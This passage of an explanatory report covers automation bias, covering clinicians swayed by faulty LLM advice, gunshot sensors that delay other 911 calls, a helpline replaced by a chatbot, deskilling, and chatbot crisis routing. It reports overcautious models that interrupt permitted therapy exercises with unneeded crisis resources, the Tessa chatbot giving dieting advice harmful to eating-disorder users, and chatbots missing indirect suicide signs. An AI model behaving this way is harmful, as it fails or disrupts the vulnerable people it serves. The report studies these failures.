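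But the group with varying reliability had the same instructions and caught far more of the failures, while doing about as well on the other two tasks. The constant-reliability group could apparently have caught more without doing measurably worse on those tasks. Seeing more failures doesn't explain the varying group's advantage, because some people in the constant group saw seven in every block, compared with the varying group's average of four and a half, and still missed most of them. The researchers had also predicted the difference, so their explanation was more than a label applied after the fact.

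Dekker and Hollnagel are more persuasive about accident reports. If a hospital finds that a nurse missed a failing monitor because she was complacent, it still needs to know how many patients she had, what the screen showed, and how often the monitor had been wrong before.

It is also unclear how much of automation bias is specific to machines, since some of it may be a general tendency to defer to advice. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made physicians less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a radiologist.

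### Trials with clinicians and AI advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested how doctors respond to errors from a chatbot. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could look at GPT-4o's suggestions if they wished. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

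Physicians given faulty AI suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the faulty suggestions lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of the physicians consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

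The course did not protect participants in the trial, but because all of them could use the AI, we can't tell whether they would have done better without it. Other work suggests that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support helped greatly, but incorrect recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below what people achieved on their own.

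In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones, and their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the AI had the wrong one. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (65%). They did so in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign these judgements at random, so the second group of questions may have been harder, but a citation that appears to support a wrong answer still seems to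 make physicians more likely to give up a correct one.

Experience only partly protects people from accepting a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Real products may be wrong much less often, which would mean fewer errors but also less practice at catching them.

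In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether clinicians working with an AI system diagnose better than the AI alone. Some of the 70 clinicians got the AI's opinion before forming their own, and others got it after. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), both groups did better than clinicians with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. The clinicians must have caught few of the AI's errors, or made about as many new ones as they caught.

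Evidence from real clinics is scarcer and somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared physicians' notes written with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The physicians therefore do not seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The trial included no planted errors, so it provides little evidence about whether they would have caught one.

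### Which countermeasures worked

The easiest countermeasure to add is a warning. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases and then told them that ChatGPT disagreed with their diagnosis. Of the students who saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, 15.9% changed their diagnosis, compared with 15.3% of those who did not. The students gave the advice half the weight that people typically give advice in similar experiments, so there was little trust for the warning to reduce. A warning might have more effect on someone who believes everything ChatGPT tells them, but the trial provides no evidence that it would.

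Explaining an AI's answers only sometimes reduces over-reliance on it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection.

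Showing sources can help people reject wrong answers, as *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research. Chanda's results suggest that a physician who reads a source and sees that it does not support the answer can safely ignore the AI, but that a source that appears to support a wrong answer makes matters worse.

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they see the advice, for example by withholding the AI's answer until they have committed to their own. *AI Watchdog* reports that it reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do for single decisions. But three versions failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants who don't much like effortful thinking. The physicians in Chanda's study also committed to an answer first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct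 answers that the AI contradicted.

The details of the design matter too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several such functions with people who were using AI to plan and write documents. Participants missed the fewest AI errors with "Assumptions" and the most with "WhatIf". This was the only significant difference between the functions, and it was fairly small.

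A chatbot can also express doubt with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", which make people rely on it less, according to *Is That Clear?*. This helps only if the chatbot is less sure when it is wrong, and *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that models are often poor at judging their own certainty. The same paper warns that cognitive forcing takes mental effort and can lead people to reject good advice. Both side effects are more serious in an emergency, when a patient may have little time and be hardly able to think.

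Most of these measures address errors of commission, because they change how an answer looks or when it appears. They do little to help a nurse who is not looking at the monitor. In the flight simulation, the most effective measure against errors of omission was to give people no other tasks. A hospital could assign one nurse only to watch the monitors, but this would use up the nursing time that the monitors were probably bought to save.

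Varying the reliability also worked very well, but hospitals should not deliberately make their monitors less reliable. They could instead stage failures at unpredictable times, under safe conditions, and tell nurses afterwards which ones they had missed. This would give nurses feedback that real failures are too rare to provide. The simulation supports this idea only indirectly, because its participants experienced varying reliability from the start rather than after months with a dependable machine.

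Software could also hand the job back to people periodically. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, participants alternated between ten minutes of manual work and ten minutes with one task automated. They showed no lasting loss of performance when they took the task back. But while a task was automated, they noticed only 25% to 50% of the small irregularities the researchers had built into it. Regular manual work may help people keep their skills, but the experiment did not test whether it makes them better at catching real failures.

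### How far the results apply to the public

The 1993 experiments are often cited in discussions of pilots, but the participants in the 1992 report were adults who had practised the tasks for ten minutes. In that respect, the results apply at least as well to the public as to professionals. However, the participants had an explicit duty to watch the gauges, which most people at home do not.

Drivers of partially automated cars are perhaps the best example of ordinary people with a duty to supervise a machine. The car steers and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road and stay ready to take over. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, found that manufacturers relied largely on instructing drivers and on alerting them once they seemed inattentive. In a Tesla of about 2017, the driver first got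 a message to hold the wheel. About 30 seconds later, another message said that the system would be unavailable for the rest of the drive, and the car began to slow. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than 800 metres in 30 seconds.

Cabrall and colleagues say a natural starting point is to avoid giving people this supervisory role at all, but fewer than about 5% of the influential studies they surveyed recommended doing so. Around 70% or more suggested supporting the supervisor's thinking or making better use of the surroundings. Designers of home alarms and health apps face the same choice, usually with less control over who supervises.

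Complacency in the strict sense probably applies best to people who have used a device for a long time. Someone who has worn a fall detector for two years without trouble may stop carrying a phone around the house. Regular chatbot users may become complacent in a similar way. They ask dozens of questions about colds and rashes, and because most of these ailments would have cleared up whatever the answer was, they rarely discover a mistake. Scott Winters says he had been using ChatGPT for about a year when he asked it about his dizziness. None of the trials with clinicians lasted long enough to test how trust builds up this way.

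The experiments on wrong advice are closer to a single question asked in an emergency, but a patient usually has less to check the answer against than a doctor does. Novices did worse than experts in the mammogram study. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that more training strongly protected radiology residents from automation bias, though it tested only 20 of them. If this pattern extends to people without medical training, they would be even more vulnerable. The trial by Bean and colleagues is consistent with this, since its participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

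Not everyone trusts machines too much. The medical students mostly ignored ChatGPT, and alerts that were usually false alarms did not measurably help Copenhagen's dispatchers. In one experiment that Gawron reviews, students used an automated aid only 35% of the time under normal conditions and 50% when they were busy. People who distrust chatbots may be less likely to consult one about chest pain, so those who do could be more trusting than the average participant in an experiment.

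A person alone at home with a chatbot may catch almost none of its mistakes. In that case, *c* in the earlier formula is close to zero from the start, and complacency can't reduce it much further. But if the woman with chest pain would otherwise have called her sister or a nurse line, whoever answered might have asked about the ache in her arm.

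## How automation weakens the human service beside it

Automation can leave people worse off even if they never use it. Someone who calls 911 about an intruder may wait longer because the nearest officers are checking an automatic alert. Someone who calls a helpline may find that it closed after the charity running it began promoting a chatbot. When software breaks down, the staff who have to take over may be too few or out of practice.

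### How gunshot alerts send out the police

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones on buildings and streetlights that about 170 cities use to detect gunfire. Software picks out possible gunshots and locates them by comparing when the sound reached different microphones. An employee of the manufacturer, SoundThinking, then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. This typically takes less than a minute, according to VerBruggen's 2025 review for the Manhattan Institute, *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*.

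The main attraction of automated gunshot detection is that it doesn't depend on anyone calling 911. An often-cited 2016 estimate is that only 12% of gunfire incidents lead to a 911 call about gunshots. If someone is wounded on an empty street, an alert may be the only way anyone else learns of it.

But each alert also needs officers. Chicago's dispatchers gave alerts the same priority as 911 calls about an imminent threat to life, and sent the same officers to both. The officers had to search within 25 metres of the location for victims, witnesses and evidence, which took about 20 minutes. The city sent an average of more than three officers to each of about 70 alerts a day, which used roughly 75 hours of police time.

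### Slower help for other callers in Chicago

Chicago switched on ShotSpotter gunshot sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts, a few at a time, between January 2017 and May 2018. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) uses this rollout to compare changes in response times between districts with and without the sensors, a method called difference-in-differences. For 911 calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, and officers arrived 13% later. The chance of an arrest fell by 9%.

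In their 2024 draft, which covered all top-priority 911 calls from 2016 to 2022, the dispatch delay was 23% and the other two figures were the same. The delays added about one minute to an average of five before dispatch, and nearly two minutes to an average of 13 before arrival. Only 3% of these calls led to an arrest, so a 9% drop means about three fewer arrests per 1,000 calls.

Delays were longer when officers were scarce or alerts were common. Dispatch took 27% longer on days when a district had fewer officers than usual, and 14% longer on better-staffed days. Officers arrived nearly three minutes later between 3pm and 11pm, when alerts were common, but the delay in arrival was close to zero between 7am and 3pm, when there were few. Within the covered districts, each additional alert in a day was associated with six more seconds before dispatch and eight more before arrival. Days with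 a lot of gunfire may be busy for other reasons too, but this pattern would be expected if alerts were using up officers' time.

Police also arrived 69 seconds later at calls for emergency medical services. The delay would make little difference to the woman with chest pain, because an ambulance crew can normally go straight into her home. But it could matter a good deal to someone with a stab wound, because Chicago's crews are supposed to wait for police before entering a dangerous scene.

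The study has some weaknesses. Arrival times were missing for about 45% of calls, probably because officers did not report them, although dispatch times were complete. Chicago also opened new police data centres in many districts within a few months of installing the sensors. Accounting for these centres or leaving out 2020 barely changed the results. When the researchers compared only the 12 covered districts with one another, the estimates still pointed to delays but were much less certain.

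Waiting times can grow much faster than workload, so a small amount of extra work could produce a delay of more than a fifth. The covered districts averaged about six alerts a day, which added around 8% to a typical district's 73 or so daily top-priority 911 dispatches. In the simplest queueing model, with one officer who is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average wait is proportional to *u* / (1 − *u*). If the officer is busy 80% of the time, 5% more work raises *u* to 84% and lengthens the wait by 31%. If the officer is busy only half the time, the same 5% increase lengthens the wait by about 11%. A police district has many officers, so these numbers do not apply directly, but they show why an understaffed force would suffer most.

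### Faster response to gunfire in other cities

Other evaluations have been more favorable to ShotSpotter, mainly because they measured how quickly police reached gunfire. In *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, Cook and Soliman (2024) studied a one-year pilot in three square miles of Durham, North Carolina. The median response time to gunshots reported by residents fell 1.2 minutes more there than in the rest of the city.

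Cook and Soliman also considered the effect on other callers. Alerts without a matching call from a resident led to 2.3 extra deployments a day, which added about 2% to the city's second-priority calls. They concluded that any delay to other calls was probably small, but they did not measure it. Durham had also raised the priority of every gunshot report in the city on the day the pilot began, which may have delayed other callers more than the sensors did. In a footnote, Cook and Soliman say they "do not endorse" an earlier version of the Chicago findings, but they give no reason.

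In Fayetteville, also in North Carolina, officers watch for alerts on an app and send themselves to the scene if they are free. *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025) found that police set off about 69 seconds after an alert, compared with 204 seconds after a 911 call about gunshots, and arrived about two minutes sooner. People who called 911 about gunshots in the covered zones did not wait longer for a dispatch than people elsewhere. But the data covered only calls involving firearms, so the study could not show whether someone reporting a burglary or a heart attack waited longer.

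Piza, Mohler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*, used GPS data from patrol cars in Kansas City and Chicago. They timed arrivals from the moment a car came within 500 metres of the scene, which leaves out the wait for a free officer. Kansas City police took 267 seconds after an alert and 391 seconds after a 911 call about shots fired. When someone had been shot and survived, police were slower after alerts than after calls.

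The evidence from Detroit is mixed. *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology* compares areas that got the sensors in March 2021 with areas that got them in October 2022. Gunshot-related calls for service, which include the alerts, rose by 322%, but other top-priority calls fell by 10.4%, and police travel times did not change significantly. The drop in other calls may have offset some of the extra work. Travel time normally excludes any delay before an officer sets off, which accounted for more than half of the delay in Chicago.

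| City | Response to gunfire | Response to other emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Last 500 metres about 10 seconds faster for alerts than for 911 calls | Dispatch 22% slower, arrival 13% later |
| Durham | Median 1.2 minutes faster than expected | Not measured; evaluators thought any delay was small |
| Fayetteville | Arrival about two minutes faster for alerts than for 911 calls | Not measured |
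| Kansas City | Last 500 metres about two minutes faster for alerts than for 911 calls | Not measured |
| Detroit | Median 0.7 minutes faster for alerts than for 911 calls | No significant change in police travel time |

These results are compatible because officers answering a gunfire alert are unavailable for other calls. An alert can reach the police before anyone calls, so the nearest free officers can get to the gunfire sooner. But if a woman two streets away calls 911 about a man breaking in while they are searching for shell casings, the dispatcher has to find another officer, who may be busy or farther away. Police then reach her later than they otherwise would. In a city with plenty of officers or very few alerts, this delay may be too small to notice.

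Mean response times can obscure how police manage this conflict. Detroit's mean was 39 minutes for alerts and 12 minutes for 911 calls about gunfire, but the medians were 6.9 and 7.6 minutes, according to Michigan Advance's *As Detroit weighs renewal, ShotSpotter data raises cost-benefit questions* (2026). A small number of very long waits must have raised the mean for alerts. Daniel Lawrence, who studies gunshot detection, suggested that when police are busy, they may put off an alert they suspect is false. This would protect other callers but could leave a real victim waiting.

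A formal rule could do this more reliably. In Durham, 825 alerts came without a 911 call, and officers confirmed a shooting in only 9% of them and found a wounded person in two cases. In Fayetteville, more than half of such alerts were for a single shot. Both evaluations suggest giving alerts with few shots and no 911 call a lower priority, or sending one car instead of two. A single shot can kill, so a slower response carries some risk, but responding to these alerts at full priority can also lead to a death by delaying help for another caller.

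### Whether residents stop calling

Residents may also be less likely to call 911 if they assume the sensors have already alerted police. Two members of a team that studied Detroit told The Conversation (2026) that 911 calls about gunshots initially fell by 47% in covered areas, then returned to their old level after about a year. In Kansas City, Piza and colleagues found 22.2% fewer calls for service about shots fired in the covered area than in comparable places. In Durham, such calls fell by 11.8% in the pilot area and 2.1% elsewhere, but Cook and Soliman say the gap could simply reflect different trends in gunfire.

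*ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (2026), a brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School against renewing Detroit's contract, interprets the initial drop in calls there as a decline in reporting, not in shootings. That is plausible, since shootings seem unlikely to fall by nearly half and then rebound within a year. If the brief is right, this was diversion, although residents were relying on a machine they had never used themselves. It is encouraging that people started calling again, but the reason is unclear.

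A drop in calls would be dangerous because the sensors miss many shootings. During Durham's pilot, residents called 911 about 50 of the 52 known incidents that left someone wounded or dead, while ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26. ShotSpotter is not designed to detect shots fired indoors, but eight of its misses were due to equipment failure or human error. Calls also help officers judge how seriously to take an alert. Officers confirmed a shooting in 45% of cases with both a call and an alert, five times the share for alerts alone.

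### After Chicago switched the sensors off

Chicago ended its ShotSpotter contract in September 2024, which allowed a rough test of whether response times would recover. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compares the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025. Response times for top-priority calls other than gunshots fell by 2.36 minutes in areas that once had sensors and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere. The difference, about a minute and a quarter, is similar to the delay that Topper and Ferrazares found.

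The project's headline figure, a 4.2-minute improvement, is much less useful because it compares spring and summer with autumn and winter and includes a citywide improvement of about two minutes. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* rightly criticises both problems. Its objection that areas with sensors had far more crime than areas without them also applies to the year-on-year comparison. Robert Vargas, who led the project, told a city council committee that he had not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). The comparison therefore adds only modest support to the earlier study.

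SoundThinking also cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab estimate that ShotSpotter saved about 85 lives a year in Chicago. Shooting victims in covered areas were about four percentage points less likely to die once the system was running, and those areas had 2,124 shootings in 2023. The Crime Lab put the chance of such a benefit at roughly three in four. If the estimate is right, the lives saved could easily outweigh the harm from delaying other callers by a minute or two. But nobody has estimated how many people died or were seriously injured because of those delays, so the net effect on safety is unknown.

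### A helpline that closed as its chatbot launched

An organisation can replace a human service more deliberately. In March 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) told staff that it would close its helpline, which had run for more than 20 years, and move to a chatbot called Tessa around June 1. About six paid staff and up to 200 volunteers ran the helpline, which had served nearly 70,000 people the year before, according to the US broadcaster NPR.

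Four of the staff had just won a vote to form a union. One of them, Abbie Harper, wrote in the magazine Labor Notes that they had asked for adequate staffing and more training, not higher pay. She said that four days after officials certified the result, they learned they would lose their jobs, and she accused NEDA of using the chatbot as cover for breaking the union.

NEDA said it had been considering the closure for three years. Since the pandemic, more people had been contacting the line about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or abuse, and NEDA argued that volunteers without crisis training should not be responsible for handling these contacts. It worried about legal liability, and some people were waiting a week or more for a reply. It also denied that the chatbot was meant to replace the helpline.

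Both accounts could be partly true. A helpline that takes a week to reply is a poor fallback in an emergency, and a suicidal caller might have been safer with a trained crisis counsellor. But the union had demanded more staff and training to address the same problems, and NEDA could have tried to meet those demands. If NEDA would have closed the line anyway, the chatbot did not cause the loss, but having a replacement to offer may have made the decision easier.

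Tessa was a poor substitute for a helpline. Researchers designed it to guide people through a short course on body image, using prewritten replies. In a trial with about 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, those who used it became less concerned about their weight and shape. This was good evidence that Tessa could help with prevention, but not that it could help someone in distress who might otherwise have called a helpline.

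In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, published advice from NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, to lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. This advice could be dangerous for someone with anorexia, though it might be ordinary on a diet website. NEDA withdrew Tessa the next day. It said Cass, which ran the chatbot, had added generative AI without NEDA's knowledge. Cass said its contract allowed the change.

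NEDA did not bring the helpline back. Its website directed people to helplines run by other eating disorder charities, and to general crisis lines in an emergency. It is unclear how many former callers used them. NEDA could take down a chatbot in a day, but replacing 200 trained volunteers and their supervisors would take much longer. It had set a closing date for the helpline before it knew how the chatbot would behave with the helpline's users.

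### Losing practice

Staff who keep their jobs may get worse at doing them without automation. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had begun using AI in colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor looks. The centres then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date.

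The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

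The doctors may have become used to waiting for a mark to appear, and searched less actively when the machine was off. This was not automation complacency, because they knew it was off.

There are other possible explanations. The doctors examined different patients in the two periods, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so they may have been more rushed or tired. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which is also below the earlier 28.4% and suggests that something besides skill had changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients. Three months is also a short time for highly experienced doctors to lose a skill. The study is a good reason to test people regularly without AI, but it is weak evidence of how quickly their skills decline.

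Some skills may last longer than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues reported on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the plane well by hand. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as tracking their position without a map display and working out what to do next.

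Emergency call-takers may also lose skills that software takes over. Someone who has used dispatch software for ten years can probably still talk to a frightened caller, but may struggle to remember which ambulances are free or to find an address without a map on the screen. New staff may never have learned to do these things. If an AI takes the simple calls, trainees also lose the easy practice that used to prepare them for hard ones.

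### What staff do when the software fails

When a dispatch centre's software fails, call-takers usually write the details on paper forms and hand them to a dispatcher, who contacts crews by phone or radio. Someone tracks which crews are free, often on a whiteboard. If the phones fail too, the centre may be able to divert calls to a neighbouring centre. These procedures can work well, but they are slower and depend on people remembering every step.

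The London Ambulance Service had to go back to paper in 1992. Until that October, call-takers filled in a form for each call, and a conveyor belt took the forms to a colleague who looked for duplicates. Other staff then chose an ambulance and contacted the crew. The service replaced almost all of this with a computer system on October 26. According to the official inquiry, published in 1993, the system soon had the wrong locations for ambulances. It sometimes sent two to the same patient or failed to send the closest one. People called again when no ambulance came, which added to the number of calls.

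The next afternoon, staff returned to a partly manual method. They still entered calls into the computer but printed the details and chose the ambulances themselves. Early on November 4, the system slowed and then froze. Restarting it did not help, and the backup computer failed to take over because nobody had tested it with the printers. Staff went back to paper and sent ambulances by phone and radio.

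The inquiry found that the disruption was limited because the system failed in the early hours of the morning, when there were few calls. Staff had also been working from printouts for a week and had used the old paper system until the month before, which probably helped. Staff at a centre that has relied on its software for 20 years lack that recent practice, and their software could fail at a busy time, such as a Saturday night.

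Drills can preserve some of this practice. A useful drill would have staff take calls without prompts or a map, ask callers where they are, and track crews by hand for long enough that mistakes begin to matter. It should include the night shift and people who joined after the software arrived. Managers should also measure how many calls an hour their staff can handle on paper. Drills cannot replace staff the centre no longer employs, so the centre also needs a minimum number on each shift.

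### How quickly a queue builds up

Suppose a centre receives 1,000 calls an hour. An AI system handles 600 of them, which leaves 400 for staff who can answer 450. On a normal day, the centre seems to have people to spare.

Then the AI fails, and all 1,000 calls an hour go to the staff. They can still answer only 450, so the queue grows by 550 an hour. After half an hour, 275 callers are waiting. The staff need about 37 minutes to answer them all, so the next person to call will wait that long, even if they are having a heart attack.

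The queue would also last long after the failure ended. If the AI comes back after half an hour but takes only its usual share of new calls, the staff again receive 400 calls an hour and can answer 450. The queue then shrinks by 50 calls an hour and takes five and a half hours to clear.

These figures assume that staff work at their normal speed and that nobody hangs up. If paper forms slow staff by a fifth, to 360 calls an hour, the wait after half an hour rises to about 53 minutes. If staff have practised keeping calls short and can answer 675 an hour, the wait falls to about 14 minutes. Some callers will give up, which shortens the queue but may leave them without help. Others will hang up and call again, which makes it harder to tell how many people are waiting.

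Adding more staff shortens the wait further. If staff can answer *s* calls an hour, the wait after a half-hour failure is (1,000 − *s*) / 2*s* hours.

| Calls staff can answer per hour | Callers waiting after half an hour | Wait for the next caller |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 275 | 37 minutes |
| 600 | 200 | 20 minutes |
| 800 | 100 | 7.5 minutes |
| 900 | 50 | 3.3 minutes |

A centre with enough staff for all 1,000 calls would have no queue, but the AI would not reduce its staffing costs. Most centres will want something in between, which might include off-duty staff who can come in quickly or an agreement with a neighbouring centre. The neighbour is less useful if it relies on the same AI supplier, since both systems could fail at once. Separate lines for emergencies and other calls would also help, provided staff answer the emergency line first, but people who call the wrong line with an emergency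 would still wait in the longer queue.

The risk is smaller if the AI only adds to what staff can already do. If New Orleans' system for crash calls failed, callers would wait about as long as they would have without it, provided the city had not left jobs unfilled because of it.

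## Crisis routing from a chatbot to human help

A well-staffed crisis line helps only the people who reach it. When someone tells a chatbot they are thinking about suicide, the chatbot has to detect the danger, ask about it, respond without driving the person away, and offer a way to reach human help. The person then has to reach someone, and ideally the company checks that they did. Chatbots now respond to explicit disclosures fairly consistently, at least at first. They do much worse with people who only hint at danger or don't want the help offered. Nearly all the evidence concerns suicide and self-harm, so it applies less well to medical emergencies such as chest pain.

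### Detecting danger

A chatbot's model may detect danger as it writes a reply, or a separate classifier may scan the conversation for signs of danger. Either way, so few users are in danger that even a good detector will mostly flag people who are not.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose the same share of a million users, or 1,500 people, are in danger. A detector with 90% sensitivity would find 1,350 of them and miss 150. With 99% specificity, it would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only 1,350 of its 11,335 flags, about 12%, would be correct.

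Detectors can look much better than this in tests. Koko is an app where people post about their problems and help one another. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock) reports that Koko's classifier had a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 98%, and that 90% of its flags were right. The 90% figure was possible only because roughly one in five posts in the test sample were crisis posts. Among the million chatbot users above, the same classifier would find 960 people in danger and flag 19,970 others, so fewer than 5% of its flags would be right.

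Human review can remove many of the mistakes. Koko sent uncertain cases to three trained moderators, who took 77 seconds on average. If reviewers confirmed 95% of the correct flags in the first example and dismissed 95% of the false ones, about 1,280 correct flags and 500 false ones would remain, so 72% would be correct. But at the same rates, a service with 800 million weekly users would produce about nine million flags a week. Checking them all at five minutes each would take nearly 19,000 full-time reviewers, so companies are likely to reserve human review for the most serious flags, or for users who have signed up for a particular feature.

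The people a detector misses are unlikely to be a random sample of those in danger. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in conversations with simulated teenagers. The chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where such signs came up. Telling the models that the user was a teenager and that safety came first did not lower this rate. Saved reasoning from some models suggests they rarely overlooked a warning sign completely. In 30% of opening turns, they mentioned the sign but did not treat it as a safety concern.

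### Asking about the danger and responding to it

A direct question can help distinguish someone in danger from someone quoting a song lyric. Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026 (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, 2026). Each began with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and the chatbots asked about the user's safety in 73% of their first replies.

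People do not always answer reliably when asked whether they are in crisis. When Koko asked the people it had flagged, about a third said no. Roughly half of these said the system had misread them, and the rest said they had been writing about someone else. Yet when Koko followed up hours later, 41% of the first group and 48% of the second reported using a crisis service, about the same rate as everyone else. Some had presumably denied being in crisis because they feared what would happen if they admitted it. A chatbot that drops the subject when a user says "I'm fine" will therefore miss some people who need help.

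A chatbot can recognise a danger and still respond badly. In SAFE-Teen, replies failed 66% of the time when the model's reasoning did not identify the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but did not plan all the necessary actions, and 14% when it planned them all. The cases in the last group may have been easier, but the gap suggests that better detection alone would achieve little.

A chatbot can also respond too strongly. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on simulated therapy exercises, including one kind in which a patient with post-traumatic stress deliberately relives a frightening memory. Models defeated the purpose of this exercise by interrupting it to calm the patient or by inserting crisis resources. At the highest severity level, three of the four models scored only 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness.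 LLMs did the scoring, and people chatting at home are not in a structured exercise, so this is weak evidence that an unnecessary helpline number harms ordinary users. But it does suggest that the 9,985 wrong flags could do harm even if the chatbot only displays some text.

### Five ways to offer human help

A company that does more without the user's agreement misses fewer people who are in danger and reluctant to accept help, but it also does more harm when it wrongly judges someone to be in danger.

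| Option | What the user has to do | When the flag is wrong | When the flag is right, a typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed number | Decide to call, then dial | The user sees a notice they don't need | The user ignores it |
| One-tap calling | Tap, then talk | Some unnecessary calls | The user doesn't want to talk, or is on a device that can't call |
| Warm handoff | Agree to the transfer | A counsellor spends time on someone who is safe | The user gives up in the queue |
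| Notice to a trusted contact | Set it up in advance | A friend gets a frightening message | The friend is asleep or doesn't know what to do |
| Automatic call to police | Nothing | Police turn up at the home of someone who is safe | Police have no reliable address |

If the detector in the example called the police automatically, it would send them to more than seven safe people for every person in danger. Human review would improve that ratio a good deal, but about 500 of every million users would still get a needless visit. Showing those 500 people a phone number instead would hardly matter, so it makes sense to use a low threshold for displaying a number and a much higher one for contacting anyone else.

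Automatic calls also face practical obstacles. A former dispatcher writing in Police1, a US trade publication, explains that a chat service often has no dependable address for a user, who may be on hotel Wi-Fi or a borrowed device. The call would have to reach the right one of many local 911 centres, and the dispatcher would need a number to call back. The former dispatcher favours giving the user a button to press instead, which avoids most of the location and routing problems because the call comes from the user's own phone. The chatbot could stay on the screen, prompt the user to confirm their address, and suggest what to say. For the woman with chest pain, a button that dials 911 is probably the best of the five options, since she mainly needs an ambulance.

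The same article describes a warm handoff in which the chatbot connects the user to a crisis counsellor and passes on a short summary. The counsellor then decides whether to keep talking, send a mobile crisis team or call 911. This puts a trained person between a fallible detector and the police, but it needs a lot of counsellors. If one in ten flagged users accepted the handoff, a service with 800 million weekly users would generate about 900,000 new contacts a week. Unless the crisis lines added staff, people who had called on their own would wait longer, much as some 911 callers in Chicago did when officers were busy with gunshot alerts.

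OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature relies on friends and relatives instead. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. When the system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation, so that the user can reach out first. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short email, text message or in-app notification with no details of the chat. OpenAI's announcement describes no check on whether the contact has read the message, which matters if the contact is asleep. The feature also does nothing for users who have nobody to nominate, or who don't nominate anyone because they fear being a burden.

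### Whether people use the helplines they see

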